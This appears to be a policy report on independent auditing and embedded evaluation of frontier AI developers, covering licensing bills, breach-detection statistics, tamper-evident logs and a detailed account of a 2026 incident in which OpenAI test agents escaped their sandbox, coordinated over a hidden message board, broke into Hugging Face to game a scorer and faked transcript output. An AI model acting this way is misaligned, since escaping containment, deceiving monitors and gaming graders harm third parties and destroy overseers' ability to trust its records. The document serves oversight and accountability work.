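An IVO has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it estimates a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a model causes $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and a model with benefits worth $10 billion a year passes easily. If another IVO puts the chance at 1 in 10, the expected loss is $100 billion a year and the same model fails. Nobody has enough experience of such disasters to settle which estimate is right. The test also allows a developer to skip a cheap safeguard that would halve the risk, as long as the benefits are large enough.

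Some of the bill's other rules make the IVO's work easier to check. Applicants for a licence must submit their methods and explain how they will keep those methods up to date. Each report must describe any material limits on the IVO's access, and a developer that refuses access faces daily fines. Illinois law does not list refusal of access among the violations it fines, although an auditor given too little access could decline to sign.

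After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary receives the developer's summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion within 30 days of the report. The bill does not directly require the developer to follow every recommendation, but the regulations can make corrective action compulsory. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, such as after an incident or a substantial change to a model.

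If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, then for renewable periods of 90 days. The penalty for breaking such an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison. This emergency power is the part of the bill most like a licence, because it lets the government stop a developer from continuing, although the developer never needs permission to start.

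### Other proposals for outside auditors

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois act among the laws the bill targets. But Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, published a new outline on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws and replace only weaker ones. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the new bill text had still not been published a week later, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was drafting a competing bill on testing and audits.

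Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, and Commerce would then have to ask a federal judge to stop the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue the order first and defend it afterwards.

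Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the proposal as an early, private draft that would override some state rules on outside evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It does seem weaker in emergencies, where needing a judge could delay action by days. The routine evaluations might also be weaker, depending on the access rules, which the press reports do not describe.

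California has started with auditors rather than developers. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for IVOs, while AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling or carrying out AI audits. As the coalition describes them, neither measure requires developers to hire an auditor, but they could improve audits that developers commission voluntarily or because another state requires them. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license IVOs.

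Other states may go further. A New York State Senate bill concerns outside verifiers, hired by the developer, who would check compliance with its own framework. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported in September on a Massachusetts proposal for independent risk assessments every four months. Anthropic supported it, and OpenAI and Google opposed it.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord of September 2026, which also provides for outside auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The companies are to hire their auditors a year before the Illinois duty begins, but a company that gave its auditor too little access would not break any law.

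### A breach that lasts 14 days

Suppose a developer's framework promises that a filter against computer intrusion is always on, but the filter is off for 14 days and nothing records this. An auditor who arrives unannounced on one random day of the year has a 14/365 chance of finding it off, or about 4%. With twelve visits on independent random days, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 14/365)^12 ≈ 37%

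It takes 77 such visits a year to reach 95%.

An announced visit hardly ever catches a deliberate breach, because the developer can turn the filter back on the day before. It is only slightly better at catching an accidental one, because staff preparing for the visit will probably notice the fault and fix it.

Spreading the twelve visits out, with one on a random day each month, raises the chance of catching an accidental breach to between 41% and 46%, depending on whether the breach falls within one month or across two. But it also helps a dishonest developer, who knows after a visit on the 5th that nobody will return before the next month. Visits exactly 14 days apart would catch every accidental breach of this length but almost no deliberate ones, because the developer could predict each visit.

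| Check | Chance of catching a deliberate breach of 14 days |
| --- | --- |
| One announced visit | Close to 0% |
| One unannounced visit | 4% |
| Twelve unannounced visits | 37% |
| 77 unannounced visits | 95% |
| Yearly review of a complete and truthful log | Close to 100% |

### What a tamper-evident log changes

A log lets the auditor check days when nobody visited. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing or deleting an old entry changes every later hash. If the developer sends the newest hash to an outsider each day, the auditor can recalculate the whole chain at the end of the year and compare it with the hashes the outsider kept.

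A log that records the filter's state every hour has 8,760 entries a year, of which 336 fall within the breach. A random sample of 77 entries has a 95% chance of including at least one of these. This is the same number as for the visits, but reading 77 entries takes minutes, and a program can read all 8,760. Any missing hours would also be visible, and the developer would have to explain them.

The chance of detection now depends almost entirely on whether the log entries were true when the system wrote them. If the filter was turned off by accident, they probably were. A manager who orders staff to turn off the filter could also order them to falsify the log, but the staff would have to start at once and continue for two weeks without knowing which other records might contradict it. The developer needs to deposit hashes with the outsider often, because if it deposits one only once a year,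 it can rewrite the whole log just before the audit.

Better detection also makes the fines a stronger deterrent. At a 4% chance of detection, the $1 million maximum in Illinois deters only breaches worth less than about $38,000 to the developer. If the FRONTIER Act's daily fine applied to all 14 days, the maximum would be $14 million, which would deter breaches worth less than about $540,000. If a log made detection nearly certain and every detected breach led to the maximum fine, these thresholds would approach $1 million and $14 million.

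Because the Illinois audit is yearly, it is better suited to punishing a breach than to ending one. If the breach can happen at any time of year, the auditor will learn of it about six months later on average, plus the time the audit takes. An outside party that received the filter's status continuously could raise an alarm on the first day.

Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act expressly requires developers to keep logs of their safeguards. Illinois requires them to keep the full audit report and the information they redacted, and the FRONTIER Act adds to this the materials underlying IVO reports. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks could include safeguard logs, and an Illinois auditor could recommend them as a way to ensure compliance.

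### What an auditor can reconstruct later

Without a tamper-evident log, an auditor can still compare records that different people made for different reasons. The software's change history may show when someone disabled the filter, a customer may have complained when it came back on, and the engineers may have discussed it by email. If the developer saved its traffic, the auditor can also rerun the filter on it. Two weeks of answers to requests the filter should have blocked would be strong evidence that it was off.

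After a release, an auditor can check whether a risk assessment existed beforehand, who approved it and whether its conclusions match the test results. If the company kept the old weights, the auditor can also repeat the tests. But the auditor cannot recover conversations that the company did not save, and documents rarely show whether a manager knew about a problem.

The Illinois act protects staff who work on critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the state, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform its directors every quarter. An auditor who reads these reports could learn about the 14 days even if the software left no record of them.

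The developer might not have to report the breach. Illinois requires reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a disabled filter that caused no serious harm would not normally count as one. Even the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act's definition is broader, covering any unauthorised access to the weights and any loss of control over a model, but a disabled filter would usually fall outside it too. An outsider may therefore learn of the breach only through the annual audit. The auditor then has to decide whether a developer whose filter worked on 351 days out of 365 "substantially complied".

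### How much access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model requests and read its answers. White-box access includes the weights and internal calculations, so the auditor can search more efficiently for requests that cause failures, or train the model further to reveal hidden abilities. The paper also discusses outside-the-box access to information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as its code, training data and internal evaluations.

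The developer's records matter more than the weights for checking the 14-day breach. Black-box tests in December cannot show whether the filter worked in March, and the weights contain no information about a separate filter. The weights are much more useful for checking a claim that a model cannot help to make a biological weapon, because a model that refuses every request may still have the knowledge. An audit of a whole framework covers both kinds of claim, so the auditor needs access to both the records and the weights.

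The FRONTIER Act's list of materials, records, personnel and systems could cover all of this, but it does not name weights. A developer could argue that black-box tests are all the auditor reasonably needs. That argument would be harder to make under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on federal testing, which, Biometric Update reports, would require developers to hand over code, training data, weights and details of the model's architecture on request.

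*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest level is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. An Illinois audit would probably be near the bottom. Stating the level on the first page of the audit report would help the public, who might otherwise think "substantially complied" means the same thing after two weeks of document review as after a year of monitoring.

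### Private auditors or government reviewers

Supporters of private audits argue that specialist firms can hire experts and change their methods faster than a government agency can. The IVO model comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that says it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

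The Transparency Coalition adds that an auditor's business depends on its reputation. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came to light. But the risk to its reputation did not prevent the bad audit, and investors found out too late.

The FRONTIER Act would make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from wilful misconduct. This would weaken one deterrent to careless auditing, but without some protection, few firms might accept a client whose product could cause billions of dollars in damage. An IVO could still lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That exception would give IVOs a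 good reason to put their concerns in writing.

Supporters of government review object to companies choosing their own examiners. Blumenthal wants a federal body to be "on the lookout" for threats, and the Energy Department's tests under his bill with Hawley could use classified information. A government tester also doesn't depend on the developer for future business. Opponents mainly cite the problems of the federal reviews in 2026: a small budget, the risk of political pressure and secret criteria.

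The two approaches can be combined. Private auditors could do the time-consuming work of reading logs and testing controls, while officials set the standard, repeat a sample of the audits and decide on penalties. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since the Under Secretary licenses IVOs and can order an assessment to reproduce earlier findings, but it lets the developer choose its IVO. Having the Under Secretary assign one instead would address much of the objection to private audits without requiring a large new agency.

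### A shortage of auditors

Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those who do have worked for the developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that audits in a proposed federal framework depend on methods that do not yet exist. Singer, Bateman and colleagues similarly conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

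A shortage of auditors could favour the largest developers. They can book the best auditors years ahead and help shape audit methods, while newer competitors pay more or wait longer. Licensing and registration rules keep out unqualified firms but also reduce the number of auditors available.

The cost of audits is unlikely to keep competitors out. At an illustrative $3 million a year, a developer that has just reached the FRONTIER Act's large tier would spend $9 million over three years, at most 0.9% of its AI development spending. The bill also lets IVOs hire specialist subcontractors, so a small firm that only tests for biological risks could find work without being able to assess a whole company. Waiting times are a more serious problem, and the bill addresses them mainly through an annual report to Congress on the number of IVOs, their capacity and barriers to entry.

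The IVO duty would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO that could take on a client. This protects developers from a shortage of IVOs, but it could leave the most powerful models without an adequacy review for years. The Illinois audit requirement has no such exception. A large developer that cannot find a well-qualified firm by 2028 would have to break the law or accept a weaker auditor, and most would presumably choose the weaker auditor.

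## Outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI held most of the records of the agents' actions, as a licensed developer usually would. But Hugging Face had its own logs, and OpenAI let outside researchers examine part of its evidence. The incident therefore shows how much outsiders can establish without a legal right to a developer's records if the developer cooperates.

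### What happened

An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

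Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared server meant for downloading software, and on 8 July they used the same server to reach the internet. Two days later they found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

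### Who noticed what, and when

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself, through software that uses AI to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous AI attacker and more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems, and staff traced it to ExploitGym. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already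 done so because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Hugging Face's logs had been enough to prove a break-in within days, but identifying the source required evidence from both companies.

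OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Agents had been exchanging messages on the server since May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not realise at the time how significant the messages were.

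OpenAI's monitoring therefore produced useful evidence two weeks before the break-in, but only OpenAI's staff could act on it. An outside party with the same evidence might also have misjudged it, but would have had less reason to want the test to continue. OpenAI says its new monitoring system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The outside investigation did not cover this claim.

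### What OpenAI gave the investigators

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from advanced AI, sent three researchers to OpenAI. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July, mainly about what the agents did, why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then extended it to six days over three visits.

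The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. They were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals disclosed in the report. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 of them word for word.

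OpenAI supplied a copy of the main message board and a set of transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The set of transcripts grew considerably between the first visit and the last.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Random messages traced to their author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
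| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Signs of the intrusion | Not tested |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | Signs of the intrusion | 3 of 15 about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Mostly a simple search for agents that used the message board | 99 of 100 |

The last column shows how the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete. Agents had written every message on the board, so each message should appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then used a larger sample to estimate that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

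Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead anyone. But on 3 August the investigators had proposed a broader set of data, and OpenAI preferred to continue without it because collecting it would take too long. If the investigators had not tested for completeness, they could have unknowingly published a report based on less than a third of the activity.

On the third visit, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to an agent. Because only one message had no identified author, they could be 95% confident that the missing agents wrote less than about 4.7% of the messages.

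This test has the same limit as sampling a declared log. It can reveal that an agent's transcript is missing only if the agent posted on the board, and OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board. The agents also used other channels, but OpenAI estimated that this board carried at least 95% of their unauthorised communication through the server. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

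### What the investigators found and could not check

About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their task. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered warning a human, and none of those agents gave a warning.

The investigators also found that some of the transcripts were unreliable, because agents had learned to fake the output of commands. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain faked output. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

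The investigators discovered this only on their third visit. If the first 285 transcripts had contained false results at the same 7% rate, there would have been about 20 examples. They say their earlier search for deception had not detected the false results, so a larger sample alone might not have helped.

Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes. For example, it left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and it failed to make clear that an agent's innocent description of a malicious code change was deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

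Using a model from another developer for part of the work would reduce this risk. Hugging Face did this when it analysed its own logs, because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands. It ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

The investigation did not cover several questions that a licensing authority would ask. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, how OpenAI handled the incident, or whether its planned fixes would work. They also did not investigate how training produced the behaviour or what the agents did after 13 July. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

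The investigators also acknowledge that they depend on companies' goodwill. They knew that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this affected decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

### Where the accounts agree and disagree

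METR and Redwood published their joint report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, but OpenAI read several drafts of theirs and says their work informed its analysis. Hugging Face had already published a technical timeline, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it at length.

The Hugging Face timeline is the most independent of the three accounts. While responding to the attack, the company recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer the agents had used as a base. It matched these with its own logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. It relied on OpenAI's public statement to explain how the agents had escaped from the test environment.

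All three accounts give the same timing for the attack but differ on the motive. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI describes the attack in similar terms. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Their explanation is more convincing, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Hugging Face could see which files the agents opened but lacked most of the reasoning OpenAI had recorded.

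OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after the system had written it. The system would then have accurately recorded a result that was already false, and a cryptographic commitment made when the log was written would only have preserved the false entry.

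The public has to rely on the two companies' accounts of the extent of the damage. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests. The two statements are compatible, but both companies have an incentive to reassure their customers.

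OpenAI is the only source for the events of May. It says that agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May to create a repository on the site, and that it has no evidence of a connection with the July attack. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July, and the outside investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July.

Both companies also revised their public descriptions of the incident. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that a dated correction is not a failure of reporting, although a silent change would be. Dated corrections also help a verifier establish what a company believed at each stage.

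### How other incidents came to light

Other incidents in 2026 took longer to emerge. Australia's Medicare portal was accessed in June, OpenAI discovered this in August, and the government learned of it in September. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Google confirmed an incident only after a press report. The table separates the break-in at Hugging Face from the discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from who made the discovery.

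| Incident | Who found it | Whose logs settled it | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's | About two days |
| OpenAI's role in it | OpenAI, with Hugging Face | Both companies' | Nine days |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Probably OpenAI's | About two months, then notice in September |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic's | Up to four months before disclosure |
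| Google's incident | Press report came before Google's confirmation | Unclear | Unclear |

These few cases suggest that a victim with good monitoring can notice a break-in much sooner than the developer. They can't show how often such incidents happen, because the table leaves out any that nobody noticed. The Medicare case shows why a licence should set separate deadlines for investigating an alert and for telling the people affected.

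### Guarding against selective evidence

A developer can mislead a verifier with genuine records if it leaves out the ones that matter. The best protection is a second set of records that the developer does not control. Hugging Face's logs served this purpose in July and would have made it very hard for OpenAI to deny the break-in. No victim held comparable records of the messages that agents exchanged inside OpenAI in May and June. Many licence violations, such as skipping a safety test or using an unapproved model internally, may likewise leave no trace in anyone else's logs.

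OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights on the system that ran the server, so they could have deleted messages before the copy was made. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. Nobody outside OpenAI held commitments to its logs, such as hashes, that could have shown whether the copy was complete. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the board to an outsider every hour, it would have been possible to check for later changes. Commitments would not have recovered the 3% to 4% of the agents' activity that the investigators estimate was lost when the agents' computing environments reset.

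The investigators drew the random messages for their completeness tests, but OpenAI selected the transcripts for the first two visits. By the third visit, OpenAI had adopted a search similar to one the investigators had outlined. AI companies later promised to give evaluators standing access. Evaluators who already had it could have asked for those records before the attack.

The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, mainly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI had handled the incident, including the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. An authority would want to question the people who made that decision, and to do so without their managers present.

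OpenAI faced no penalty for missing records, because the investigation was voluntary. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the available time and computing power. The investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to check a clock, and tested the method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. Licence rules on record-keeping should therefore require a timestamp for every action.

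## Evaluators and inspectors stationed inside the company

Researchers from METR and Redwood first visited OpenAI 17 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. An embedded evaluator, who has standing access inside the developer, could have been in the building when the first alerts arrived. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

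*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's commitment to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

The companies then had to negotiate the terms. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and its position had reportedly softened by 8 October.

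### What the companies had agreed by December 2026

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The six team members have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

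Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is limited. Transluce, a nonprofit, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" for its own team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

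| Evaluator | People and time | What they can see | What they can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see | Its own findings, minus narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Records and models relevant to four agreed claims, and approved staff | Two reports, minus confidential information |
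| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Saved versions, outputs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, minus confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A few models, selected safety tests and many past transcripts | Findings on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | Model internals during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

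By December 2026, only METR's team at Anthropic had access close to what the two chief executives promised in September. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to keep its evaluators. Gyges argued in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR would have. METR's right to publish gives it some protection, since removing the team after a critical report would look like retaliation, but no law obliges Anthropic to keep evaluators. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce will expire. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

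### What standing access can show

A visiting inspector sees the company only during the visit and usually learns about the rest of the year from documents. An evaluator stationed there can compare what the company planned in March with what it did in June. If the company drops a safety test from its schedule, the final safety report may not mention the change, but an evaluator who saw the original schedule can ask about it.

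Near misses are another example. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an alert showed agents misusing a server during a test, and OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. An annual auditor might have found that decision months later, among the records of thousands of other alerts. An evaluator who read each day's alerts could have asked on 28 June who made the decision and why.

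Evaluators inside the company can also see how staff use models between releases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version come too late for risks that arise during internal use. These tests also reveal little about the company's procedures, for example whether its monitors cover every deployment.

The best evidence so far of what deep access adds comes from an assessment that METR began before Amodei's commitment. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from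 figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement left out how close the estimate was to two, though it was not false. METR read the private version and agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

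### What the company can still keep out of view

An embedded evaluator can examine only the systems the company connects to the evaluator's tools and talk only to the people it makes available. If an unapproved model runs on a cluster that is not connected, the evaluator cannot find it through those tools, however long they stay. Automated monitoring of whole data centres would be better at detecting such a cluster, provided the verifier knew the data centre existed.

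Anthropic's three exclusions seem reasonable, but each limits what METR can verify. Without customer data, METR cannot sample real conversations to check that customers get the approved model with its filters on. Without the architecture, it may not know how many weights the model uses for each token. It might then be unable to calculate training compute from the model's design and have to rely on hardware records or Anthropic's own total.

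OpenAI has more control over what its assessors learn from staff. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Assessors approached by an unapproved employee must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in the NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

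Suppose 5% of the technical staff know that the company skipped a required test. Interviews with 59 randomly chosen technical staff would probably reach at least one of them, but if the company approves the interviewees, it could leave out everyone who knows. The evaluator should draw names at random from the payroll and interview them without a manager present. In October, METR proposed private staff interviews as a standard term for developers.

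Even if an approved employee tells Apollo about the missing test, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI, whose conduct is in question, decide whether a witness's statement becomes public evidence.

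Transluce's terms let its staff study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but bar them from publishing any results about it. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but a licensing authority that read only the published report would learn nothing about internal use.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

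The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and it expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The details below describe the system before the overhaul of NRC rules that President Trump ordered in May 2025.

Each operating site normally has at least two resident inspectors, and sites with more reactors may have more. Residents are government employees who work at the plant full time and can stay at one plant for no more than seven years. Specialists from the commission's regional offices also visit to examine subjects such as radiation protection.

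Resident inspectors' right of entry comes from a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70. A nuclear plant must give them office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to identity checks and safety rules. Amodei promised evaluators similar access, but the nuclear operator is legally required to provide it. The regulation also forbids plant staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. That makes a walk through the plant close to an unannounced inspection, even though everyone knows the inspector works there.

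A resident inspector typically visits the control room, attends planning meetings, watches some of the maintenance and reads new entries in the plant's list of problems. Operators must record equipment faults and procedural mistakes in this list, including those that caused no harm. An AI developer could keep a similar list of alerts, disabled safeguards and unexpected model behaviour, recording who closed each entry and why. The OpenAI alert of 27 June would then have appeared in the list, and an inspector could have read it the next morning.

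Resident inspectors compare what they see with the limits in the plant's licence, such as how long a reactor may operate with a backup pump out of service. They do not run the plant or direct its operators. If they find a violation, the commission can demand changes, impose a fine or order a shutdown.

Permanent inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio missed one of the worst cases of damage at an American reactor. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had, over years, eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure. Inspectors knew of some symptoms, including boric acid deposits that clogged air coolers and filters. Later that year, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the agency had failed to piece together the information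 it had. The plant's operator had also given the commission false information about its inspections of the lid.

### Bank examiners and Wells Fargo

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. At the largest ones, it has permanent teams of examiners who work in or near the bank's offices all year. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. The examiner in charge normally changes every five years.

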